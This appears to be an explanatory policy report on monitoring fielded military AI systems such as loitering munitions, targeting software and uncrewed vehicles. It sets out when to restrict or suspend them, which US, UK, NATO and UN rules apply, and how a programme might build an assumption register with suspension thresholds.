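# When to Suspend Military AI Systems, and How to Review the Combined Risk of Many Deployments

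## Why approval before fielding is not enough

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, recommend which to attack, and steer uncrewed vehicles. Before such a system enters service, engineers test it and officials approve it based on the results. The tests cover a limited period and a chosen set of conditions. The system may then stay in service for years, while the weather, the enemy, the software and what its users want it to do all change. An approval that was correct when signed can therefore be wrong six months later, even if nobody has made a mistake.

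Two tasks follow from this. One is to notice when a system is operating outside the conditions of its approval, and to stop some or all of its uses. The other is to examine, at longer intervals, the combined effect of many systems on the chance of war and the spread of the technology.

### The systems concerned

A military AI system is a weapon, vehicle or decision aid whose behaviour in use depends on machine learning or autonomous software. The term covers weapons that select targets, software that proposes targets, and uncrewed vehicles.

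An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows the wording of the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition. It also explains three common terms for the operator's role. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets but an operator can watch and halt it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon proceeds alone.

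Many of these weapons are loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack and then crash into it. Some have no link to an operator. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the wreck held a processor and cameras but apparently no antenna. Nobody can recall such a weapon in flight, so any order to stop using it has to take effect before launch.

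Targeting software merges reports from many sensors and suggests what to strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender among the deployed examples. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that armed forces should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right, because targets are increasingly chosen there rather than in the drone. This matters to anyone who has to order a suspension, because one targeting program may direct many weapons, and grounding a drone leaves the program running.

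Uncrewed vehicles include ground robots such as the Estonian THeMIS, which has served in Ukraine, and American surface vessels. The US directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, but this report covers them because an unarmed boat that strays into another state's waters can still start a confrontation.

### What an approval rests on

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition to attack tanks and wants to claim that the munition will strike tanks but not farm machinery. The army's evidence is a few hundred test flights over farmland in summer. The claim also depends on an argument, usually unwritten, that the front will resemble the test range closely enough for the results to apply there.

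The argument from test results to performance in the field is fragile, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit agentic systems, meaning AI that plans and acts over many steps with little instruction. It notes that test evidence comes from one particular test item, under particular conditions, at the points testers happened to sample. That evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only so far as the system and its conditions match those tested. The review draws on public and mostly American, British and NATO documents, so classified programmes may do better than it suggests.

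An operating assumption is something the approving officials took to be true about the environment, enemy, data, software or users. The invented munition has at least four: the fields are green, enemy tanks look like the tanks in the training pictures, the software is the version used in the test flights, and crews launch the munition only at tanks.

Civilian engineers have met the same problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that a system's behaviour in development may not continue after release, because data quality falls, systems that supply the data fail, or relationships the model learned stop holding. It concludes that checks before release cannot ensure reliability unless the system is also assessed continually in use.

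### Four ways an approval lapses

The environment changes after approval. In January, snow covers the fields, and a tractor under a white tarpaulin has roughly the outline that the munition identifies as a tank. Engineers use the term brittleness for a steep loss of performance outside the training data, sometimes caused by differences that a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest data and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that repeatedly tuning a system for one region can make it worse in others, including regions that its training data covered. Degradation is a lasting fall in how well a system performs its task, whatever the cause.

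Enemies adapt as well. Tank crews learn how the munition recognizes tanks, weld mesh cages over their turrets to break up the outline, and leave plywood tanks beside a working farm. The munition then misses the real tanks and attacks the farmyard. Because an enemy searches for the model's weaknesses, a good average test score is less reassuring against deception than against snow or other weather. Some systems also keep learning in service, and Homeland Security News Wire notes that deception can distort what these systems learn as well as what they detect. The drone cases reported from Ukraine in 2026 did not involve this kind of learning.

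The software can also change after approval. Suppose the supplier retrains the model on pictures of caged tanks, and the new version recognises the cages but also mistakes hay trailers for tanks. Retraining adjusts the model as a whole, so fixing one behaviour can change another. Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 treat AI-written code as unverified and require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such code review catches programming errors, but it probably won't reveal that the model mistakes hay trailers for tanks, which only a new round of tests would show.

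A system can change even without an update. Richard and colleagues describe a maritime surveillance agent that keeps a memory from one watch to the next and passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations, which the relieving officer cannot tell apart. Since the version number stays the same, nothing prompts a new test. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper mostly infers such effects from how the systems work, not from field measurements.

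Finally, people start using the system for purposes it was not tested for. A battalion that is short of artillery shells begins to launch the munition at supply lorries, and the munition hits them reliably. Nobody tested whether it can distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, because nobody planned to use it against lorries. Its performance has not degraded, so a monitor that tracked only the hit rate would not detect the problem.

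A material change is a change to software, mission, environment, targets or enemy countermeasures large enough to require a new review. The Department of Defense directive lists nearly the same items, and a modified weapon that differs substantially in any of them needs new approval from senior officials. But that rule depends on somebody proposing a modification, and conditions can change without one, as when snow falls or the enemy starts using mesh cages. The directive therefore also expects a monitoring regime to be in place before fielding.

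It is less clear whether programmes have one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The central office for responsible AI lacks the staff to fill the gap. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled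 Capabilities?* (2026) argues that a programme should settle these matters when it buys the system, including who will monitor it, what evidence should trigger retraining, and how a changed model gets authority to operate again.

### Degrees of suspension

A suspension is an order or automatic action that stops some or all uses of a fielded system until stated conditions hold. A restriction is a partial suspension, which removes some functions, places or target types and leaves the rest in use. A suspension threshold is a limit, in writing before use begins, whose crossing requires one or the other. For the munition, the choices look like this:

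- Remove one function. The munition may still search and report but may not attack on its own, or it may attack only away from villages. This works if engineers built the functions so that an operator can switch them off separately.

- Withdraw a software version. Every munition goes back to the previous release. This is a good remedy when the fault came with the update and no remedy for snow. It can also restore an old weakness, since the earlier version does not recognise caged tanks. The supplier has to keep the old version usable, and *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* identifies federal procurement guidance that gives agencies a basis for requiring this.

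- Stand down a unit. The battalion that attacked lorries stops using the munition, and other battalions carry on. This suits misuse, poor training and purely local conditions.

- Withdraw the whole fleet. This is the proper response when the fault sits in every copy, or when nobody yet knows where it sits.

Fleet-wide withdrawal comes up more often with software than with older weapons because many software systems share a model, supplier or data source, so one fault can make them fail together (common-cause failure). A model that mistakes hay trailers for tanks does so in every munition that carries it, whereas a cracked barrel disables only one gun.

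### Stopping too late and stopping too early

A wrong engagement is an attack on a person or object that the operators did not intend, or were not permitted, to attack. Each day that the faulty munition stays in use creates more chances for a wrong engagement. This is the argument for stopping quickly, and it is strong for the munition in the farmyard.

Suppose instead that an automatic gun protects an air base from attack drones, which arrive too fast for a crew to aim by hand. The gun tracks a friendly helicopter and nearly fires, so the commander switches it off as a precaution. Because the gun is off, the next wave of drones hits the barracks and kills some of the commander's own people. The Department of Defense directive allows for this problem by defining the minimising of failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, not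 as never engaging targets.

The decision to suspend a system depends heavily on what would replace it. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated target identification can let weapons strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, suspending it may send the unit back to artillery that scatters more widely. But the government was defending weapons it might want to build, and the paper described what the technology can do. Separate evidence is needed to show that a given system does this in its present condition.

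CSIS goes further in arguing against delay, holding that indefinite caution has risks of its own because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine. It proposes more experimentation in American training and exercises. That supports trying systems early in controlled settings, but gives little reason to keep a doubtful system in combat.

Commanders must usually decide with little evidence. Behind enemy lines, there may be few adjudicated outcomes, which are engagements whose results somebody has checked and judged right or wrong. Meanwhile, officials in Washington are pushing for speed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is meant to reform the long approval process for counter-drone weapons. The leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's programme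 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems grow and which end, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Shorter approvals are defensible where delay leaves a base open to attack, but they also leave more to be proved after fielding. Combat performance can provide that proof only if somebody records the wrong engagements as well as the successes.

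### One system, and all of them together

Escalation risk is the chance that a deployment makes a conflict start, widen or grow more violent than its parties intended. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story, and The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the sequence of events. An analyst gave a chatbot intercepted signals and details from the ship's manifest, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the intelligence more closely. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the claim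 about how close the two countries came to war is one source's opinion.

In that case a tool gave a wrong answer, but escalation can happen without one. Two rival states might post armed patrol vehicles along a border, each approved to return fire. If a frightened soldier shoots at one vehicle, it fires back, and the vehicle opposite then fires too. Within a minute, two vehicles with no faults could start a battle that neither government ordered.

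Proliferation risk is the chance that a deployment helps other states or groups obtain or use similar systems. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield. Russian military theorists repeatedly named it as a Ukrainian advantage, CSIS reports, and Moscow has begun building an equivalent called Svod. The better a system performs, the more reason a rival has to want one, so this risk would not trigger a suspension threshold based on accuracy. The example does not show that Ukraine should have done without Delta.

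These risks call for a periodic reassessment, which is a scheduled review of all deployments together. A review of one system must be finished within hours or days. It uses engagement records and ends in a decision to keep, restrict or stop that system. A periodic reassessment can take months. It requires intelligence about how rivals are responding and a list of what is deployed where, and it may recommend fewer systems on a border or tighter terms of sale even when every system is within its limits. A commander whose munitions are hitting tractors cannot wait months for a reassessment, and the office that manages the munition has little view of what a rival is building in response.

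Parts that work on their own can also fail when combined. Richard and colleagues describe three software agents that plan supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each produces a workable plan, but on a different timetable, so the fault exists only when the plans are combined. Their example involves a single system, but systems bought and tested by separate offices seem at least as exposed to this problem.

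The number of such combinations is about to grow. US Army guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, resupply boats, breaching equipment and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update and annual review of the directive on autonomous weapons. This requires regular review of the rules, but not of the deployments. A separate law requires an annual report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. That report could supply some of the facts needed to reassess deployments periodically.

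## What current rules require

Rules on military AI differ in how binding they are. Treaties and statutes are law. Internal policy, such as a Pentagon directive, binds the department's staff, but the department's leaders can waive or rewrite it. A bill has no legal force until it becomes law. A political declaration is a promise between governments, and breaking it carries no legal penalty.

Most of these texts require that someone be able to stop a system. They seldom specify a level of performance at which someone must stop it, though a few provisions come close.

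### Treaties and statutes

The clearest legal duty to stop concerns a single attack. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the crew of the loitering munition see it turn towards a tractor, and they have a link to it, they must call off the attack. The article does not oblige the army to ground its other munitions afterwards, but it does require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. An army that kept launching a munition it knew confused tractors with tanks would struggle to show that it had done so. The fault therefore limits later launches only once someone has discovered it.

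Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. It does not specify when a software update makes an existing weapon count as new. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but American policy also requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

American statutes mostly require reports. In addition to the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon must report to Congress when it waives its own rules on such weapons, under section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026. A congressional committee can use these reports to ask questions, but the reporting requirements do not oblige anyone to suspend a system.

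### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rules are internal Department of Defense policy, set out in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Operators must have clear procedures for switching system functions on and off, and senior officials verify this before fielding. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from an operator. These rules govern what the equipment and its crew can do, but they do not set how many wrong targets, such as tractors, a munition may hit before someone must switch it off.

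A modified weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from the approved version in any of these respects:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

The difference must be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the original approval. Retraining the munition on caged tanks changes its algorithms, and using it against lorries changes its targets, so both could qualify. Snow is a less clear case, because if the approval covered "farmland", the programme can argue that a snow-covered field is still farmland. How many changes the list covers therefore depends on how narrowly officials worded the approval. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only if a military department, special operations command or defence agency asks.

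Some weapons do not need senior review, including the automatic gun at the air base, provided that an operator supervises it and it fires at objects such as drones, not at people. The directive covers only weapons, so it appears to leave out stand-alone targeting software. CSIS's proposal to treat such software as a weapon system would close that gap. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

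After a weapon is fielded, the service that owns it must monitor for changes in its design or environment that call for more testing. If the weapon needs senior review, officials must also verify that somebody will monitor its data inputs and how units use it. That monitoring should reveal the battalion that is attacking lorries. But the directive does not specify whether units may keep using the weapon until the additional tests are finished. It is more explicit about repair, requiring tests before fielding to show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

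Two provisions come closer to setting a limit. Commanders must use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing, training and approval, so launching the munition at lorries breaches policy even if every shot hits. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive neither sets these thresholds nor links them to suspension. Even if researchers produce them, the minimum for putting a weapon into service may not be the right limit for keeping it there.

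The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver removes the review at which officials would check that monitoring is in place, but the separate duty to monitor still applies. Section 1061 gives Congress a way to find out about these waivers.

The department's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for the manual and, under the directive, for standards on collecting data after fielding. That office can therefore influence what evidence exists when someone proposes a suspension, but the order to suspend would have to come from elsewhere.

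Some Pentagon policy is even less binding. A 2021 memorandum sets out six tenets for responsible AI and encourages real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review, told KJZZ that the document is a memo and not a department instruction. Programme managers can therefore skip the monitoring it encourages without breaking a rule, but they must do the monitoring in the directive. Four of the ten officials in the review said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

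### The overdue update

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum issued on 5 June 2026, orders an annual review of the directive and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. By early December there was no public sign of the update. The department may have finished a version that it has not released, but until one appears, the 2023 text is the one to apply.

NSPM-11 also repealed NSM-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance. That guidance banned some uses. For uses it classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test under realistic conditions and keep monitoring afterwards. An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop the use or obtain a waiver. This written duty to stop depended on missing safeguards, not on a measured fall in performance.

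NSPM-11 ordered a replacement governance policy for national security systems, also within 90 days, to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, in budget office memorandum M-25-21, require agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that does not comply with minimum practices. NSPM-11 lets the drafters decide whether to carry over that provision, which would restore the duty to stop using noncompliant systems. It also provides for a classified annex that outsiders cannot check.

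The public text barely addresses degradation. It requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and recovering from performance degradation, but no other provision in the public text uses the term. The memorandum is more specific about suppliers, who must not be able to disable a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

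The White House justified the change by arguing that earlier administrations had imposed undue bureaucracy and slowed adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) treats the change as a loss of protection and says the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties. EPIC has a point on suspension, because NSPM-11 removed a written duty to stop and did not itself supply another.

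Other internal policy is moving towards faster use. Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent reports that the department reissued a corrected version of the memorandum in November.

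There is a good case for this rule when drones are attacking a base and a second office wants to repeat tests that the first has already done. It causes difficulty later, when a reviewer who suspects that snow is interfering with the gun's sensors must first show that a material change has created new risk, which may itself require a new test. The memorandum also allows interim approvals with time limits, which help because an expiring approval gives officials a reason to look again without having to prove a fault.

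The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them. It states that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice moves towards monitoring, the people doing it will need to know when to intervene.

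### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would go further, but none is law. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Two more proposals are sections of the House Armed Services Committee's annual defence authorisation bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

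| Proposal | What prompts a new look | What it provides on stopping | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coons-Reed bill | Three years pass, or monitoring finds a change | Operators keep a means to deactivate systems that show unintended or illegal behaviour | Introduced and referred to committee |
| HALO Act | Continuous monitoring finds a change that needs testing or legal review | A system that cannot stay within its limits ends the engagement until people have evaluated it | Introduced on 8 June and referred to the Armed Services Committee |
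| House section 1501 | Somebody reports an AI incident or vulnerability | For some incidents, the department validates its fixes before use continues | In the House committee's bill; negotiations with the Senate continue |
| House section 1513 | A periodic review falls due | Congress receives reports on which systems the department restricted or suspended | In the subcommittee's text of May; negotiations on the wider bill continue |

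The Coons-Reed bill would make each verification valid for three years, after which the system would be reviewed again as if it had never been deployed. The advantage of a fixed date is that it triggers a review even if nobody notices that conditions have changed. But three years is a long time when an enemy can weld cages onto its tanks in days, and a full review takes effort even when nothing has changed. The bill does not expressly require units to stop using a weapon whose verification has expired, although treating the system as undeployed suggests that they should. An existing verification would also cover a "substantially similar variant", so a supplier might argue that a retrained model needs no review of its own.

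Unlike the directive, one of the bill's exceptions would require comparing a weapon with what would replace it if it were suspended. The defense secretary could use a weapon without continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. Congress's defense committees would then have 30 days to object.

The HALO Act has no expiry date and relies on continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible". It requires records of target data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions that are detailed enough for a later review. Unusually for these texts, it also sets a condition for restarting. When a system breaks off an engagement because it cannot stay within its limits on time, area or targets, an evaluation must identify the deficiencies and recommend changes before preparations restart. This condition applies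 to a single engagement, but an order suspending a whole fleet could include a similar one.

The act would also forbid an uncrewed weapon that has lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that an operator had not already chosen. American forces therefore could not use drones that choose and attack their own targets without a link to an operator. Armies want such drones because enemies jam radio links, but under the act an enemy could stop a weapon from choosing targets by jamming it. Congress would have to decide whether the protection is worth losing that capability.

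Section 1501 comes closest to a performance trigger. Its definition of an incident includes an AI system that materially degrades mission performance or reliability in real use. For certain incidents, the department would need a corrective action plan and would have to confirm that the plan's measures were in place before operational use continued. Unlike the directive, the section therefore links poor performance to an interruption in use. But it sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and it covers mitigation measures "if any", so a plan with no measures would leave nothing to confirm. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the programme the first of its kind and some of its details vague.

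Section 1513 would give the department a year to rewrite its policies and would extend them to software that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions to use force. The new policies would need a timetable for periodic review and procedures for fielding systems quickly after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. The section expressly does not require the department to suspend current operations while it writes the policies, which is reasonable because a pending rewrite is not evidence that a fielded system is faulty. Reports to Congress at least every six months through 2032 would show which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. Outsiders currently cannot easily tell whether suspensions are common or very rare.

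This wording comes from the subcommittee's text of May 2026, and negotiators may change it. MeriTalk reported that the bill the full House committee approved included the incident programme. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate's version stalled after committee over total spending and the conflict with Iran. Staff began reconciling the two versions in September, and the article forecast no floor action before December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

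### Britain, NATO and international pledges

Britain's main text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Like the American directive, it is binding internal policy, but it covers AI across defence, including targeting software and unarmed boats as well as weapons. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks and manage them throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Operators can report concerns to that officer, but the policy sets no common numerical threshold for deciding when a system has become too unreliable to use.

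NATO's principles of responsible use, which allied defence ministers adopted in 2021, call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principles. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy uses similar language, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It also recommends monitoring self-learning systems to check that critical safety features have not degraded. Its commitments are phrased as what states "should" do and are not legally binding. Allies have agreed that they need to be able to deactivate a system, but they have not agreed on when to do so. Two armies fighting side by side with the same munition could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same fault.

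Binding international rules on autonomous weapons are possible but some way off. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The decision places no new duties on commanders for now. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

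### Why the rules leave out a figure

There are sensible reasons not to set a performance level in a general rule. A 5 per cent rate of wrong engagements might be intolerable for a munition used near villages and acceptable for a gun that fires only at incoming drones over open sea. The right level also depends on what the unit would use instead. And if a government published the figure, an enemy would know roughly how many times it had to deceive the weapon to get it taken out of service.

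These reasons count against setting one figure for every weapon, but not against requiring each programme to choose its own figure before fielding, classify it if necessary, and name the person who acts when the weapon crosses it. The directive already requires officials to verify that monitoring is in place, so requiring programmes to write down what the monitoring should trigger would be a modest addition. Without that requirement, a programme can comply with the directive's monitoring rules, collect good data on its weapon's mistakes, and still have no agreed point at which anybody has to stop launching it.

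## Writing down operating assumptions and setting thresholds

General rules leave the thresholds to each programme, so the officials who approve a system have to set them. A page or two is enough. It should list the officials' assumptions and, for each one, who must act and at what threshold.

### An example fleet

Suppose a brigade now has 400 of the invented loitering munitions described earlier. Officials have approved the fleet to attack armoured vehicles on open farmland. An operator watches video from each munition and can call off an attack while the radio link holds. In the tests, 2 percent of attacks were wrong engagements. The officials accepted that rate and agreed to suspend the fleet if it reached 6 percent. These figures are illustrative and are not recommendations.

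The rate is the number of wrong engagements divided by the number of adjudicated outcomes. If the brigade makes 100 attacks, checks 50 of them and finds one wrong, the rate is 2 percent. Dividing by all 100 would give 1 percent, which would be right only if the 50 unchecked attacks were all correct.

### Building the register

An assumption register is a table with one row for each operating assumption. The test report is the easiest place to start, because nobody has measured the effect of any condition that stayed the same throughout the tests. If every test flight took place in summer, "no snow" belongs in the register. Operators, intelligence officers, and anyone whose job is to think of ways to defeat the munition can add to the register.

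Each assumption has to be something that a person can check. "The enemy will not adapt" is certainly an assumption, but nobody can measure it. "Fewer than one in five enemy tanks carry cages" is better, because an analyst can count cages in drone footage. The brigade's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Measure | Data source | Limit | Required action | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
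| Weather and terrain: open farmland without snow | Snow on the ground | Morning drone photographs | Any lying snow | Search and report only, no attacks | Brigade weather officer |
| Target types: crews attack only armoured vehicles | Target named in each launch order | Launch log | One launch at anything else | Stand down the unit and retrain it | Battalion commander |
| Civilian presence: nobody lives or works near the target | People and civilian vehicles within 500 metres | Drone watch before launch | Any sighting | No launch into that area | Targeting officer |
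| Enemy countermeasures: few cages or decoys | Share of tanks with cages; decoys attacked | Drone footage, wreckage | 20 percent of tanks, or two decoys in a week | Attack only targets an operator has confirmed; send footage to the test team | Brigade intelligence officer |
| Age of intelligence: the sighting is recent | Minutes since the last confirmed sighting | Time stamp on the report | 20 minutes | Look again before launch | Launch crew commander |
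| Software version: the one that engineers tested | Version number and file check | Automatic check at start-up | Any mismatch | Do not launch | Maintenance officer |
| Communications: the operator can call off an attack | Share of flights that keep the link until impact | Ground station log | Below 90 percent in a day | Attack only in areas clear of civilians | Signals officer |
| Operator workload: there is time to judge each target | Seconds available and seconds used | Console log | Under seven seconds available | Fly fewer munitions at once | Shift supervisor |

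The snow limit is there because nobody has tested the munition over snow. It may work well there, and a successful set of test flights over snow would be grounds for changing the limit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues noted that tuning a system for one region can make it worse in others, so the row should also record where the test flights took place.

Some rows mainly concern how the munition is used, rather than whether it works. If a crew acts on an hour-old sighting, the tank may have left and the farmer may have returned. The target-type row would show that the battalion had begun attacking lorries. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist, likewise tells American defence programmes to watch for unintended and novel uses and to confirm that the original description of the task still holds.

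The civilian limit can differ from place to place. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an argument that Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, heard from people working on American autonomous weapons. They expect to tolerate more recognition errors in a declared war zone at sea than in a city, because civilian ships have had time to leave. The assumption that the ships have left needs its own row.

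The software row has to be strict because armies can now retrain models quickly. A US Army division spent one week training models to recognise tanks before an experiment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*. At that speed, two units could easily have different models in the same munition. The file check computes a short code from the software, and any change to the file changes the code.

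Some evidence is available for setting a workload limit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that people need about three seconds to form a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so the brigade should time its own operators before relying on these figures.

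The console log should also record how many seconds operators use, because an operator who has 30 seconds and uses one is probably not checking anything. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's history of Project Maven, repeats one officer's account of approving the software's suggestions by rapidly clicking "Accept" again and again.

The last column lists posts instead of individuals because people change jobs. Whoever holds the post needs access to the data in that row and a deputy to cover while they are asleep.

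Programmes can start from the record proposed in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025). Each defence system has its own record, with eleven headings that include intended uses, known risks, internal and external components, testing and operator training. The record shows clearly who was responsible for what, but it sets no limits and requires no particular action when something changes. A worked example on facial recognition includes the question of whether the system can cope with disguises and decoys. To turn that question into a register row, someone would have to choose a number of decoys.

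Conn and colleagues warn that components can interact in unexpected ways. The conditions listed in the register can too. Thin snow and a few caged tanks might each be harmless alone but confuse the munition together. The brigade could require a review whenever two rows of the register come close to their limits on the same day.

False alarms are the other problem. Suppose each of the eight limits has a one-in-twenty chance of tripping in a given week when nothing is wrong. If the limits trip independently, at least one will trip in about a third of weeks. If every trip grounded the fleet, the brigade would soon start ignoring the register. Limits that trip easily should therefore lead to minor actions, such as taking another look at the target.

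### Two declines in performance

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by GPS signals. It does not use AI, so nothing in it could learn or drift, but its accuracy in Ukraine still collapsed within months.

Ukrainian researchers compiled results for nearly 3,000 shells fired from American M777 howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August, according to Kyiv Post. Crews went from firing about two shells for each hit to firing about 17. TURDEF, a defence news site, reports that the researchers relied on direct visual observation and blamed Russian GPS jamming.

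The 6 percent figure is rough. The Ukrainian report cautioned that its data for the later months were incomplete, and observers can count only the impacts they see. But a few missing results would not easily explain so large a fall in the success rate. The Sun Journal also reported a rate below 10 percent before Ukraine abandoned the shells, but it drew on the same confidential assessments, so its account is not independent confirmation.

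Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military stopped using the weapons because of jamming, according to The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv asked the Pentagon to upgrade the guidance. The Ukrainian assessments had found that the existing versions of the technology had lost their potential, so the 2023 figures should not be applied to a version with different guidance.

A register for the Excalibur shell would have needed a row stating that the shell can receive GPS signals, with radio measurements of jamming as the data source. Those measurements could have warned crews on a heavily jammed front before they had fired enough shells to notice the misses. The decline was also too fast for annual reviews to catch in time, since one held in January would have found nothing wrong and the next would have come months too late.

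The other decline was in Project Maven, which does use AI. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank in various kinds of imagery 84 percent of the time, against about 60 percent for Maven. Maven's figure fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Nordot, which relayed the report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

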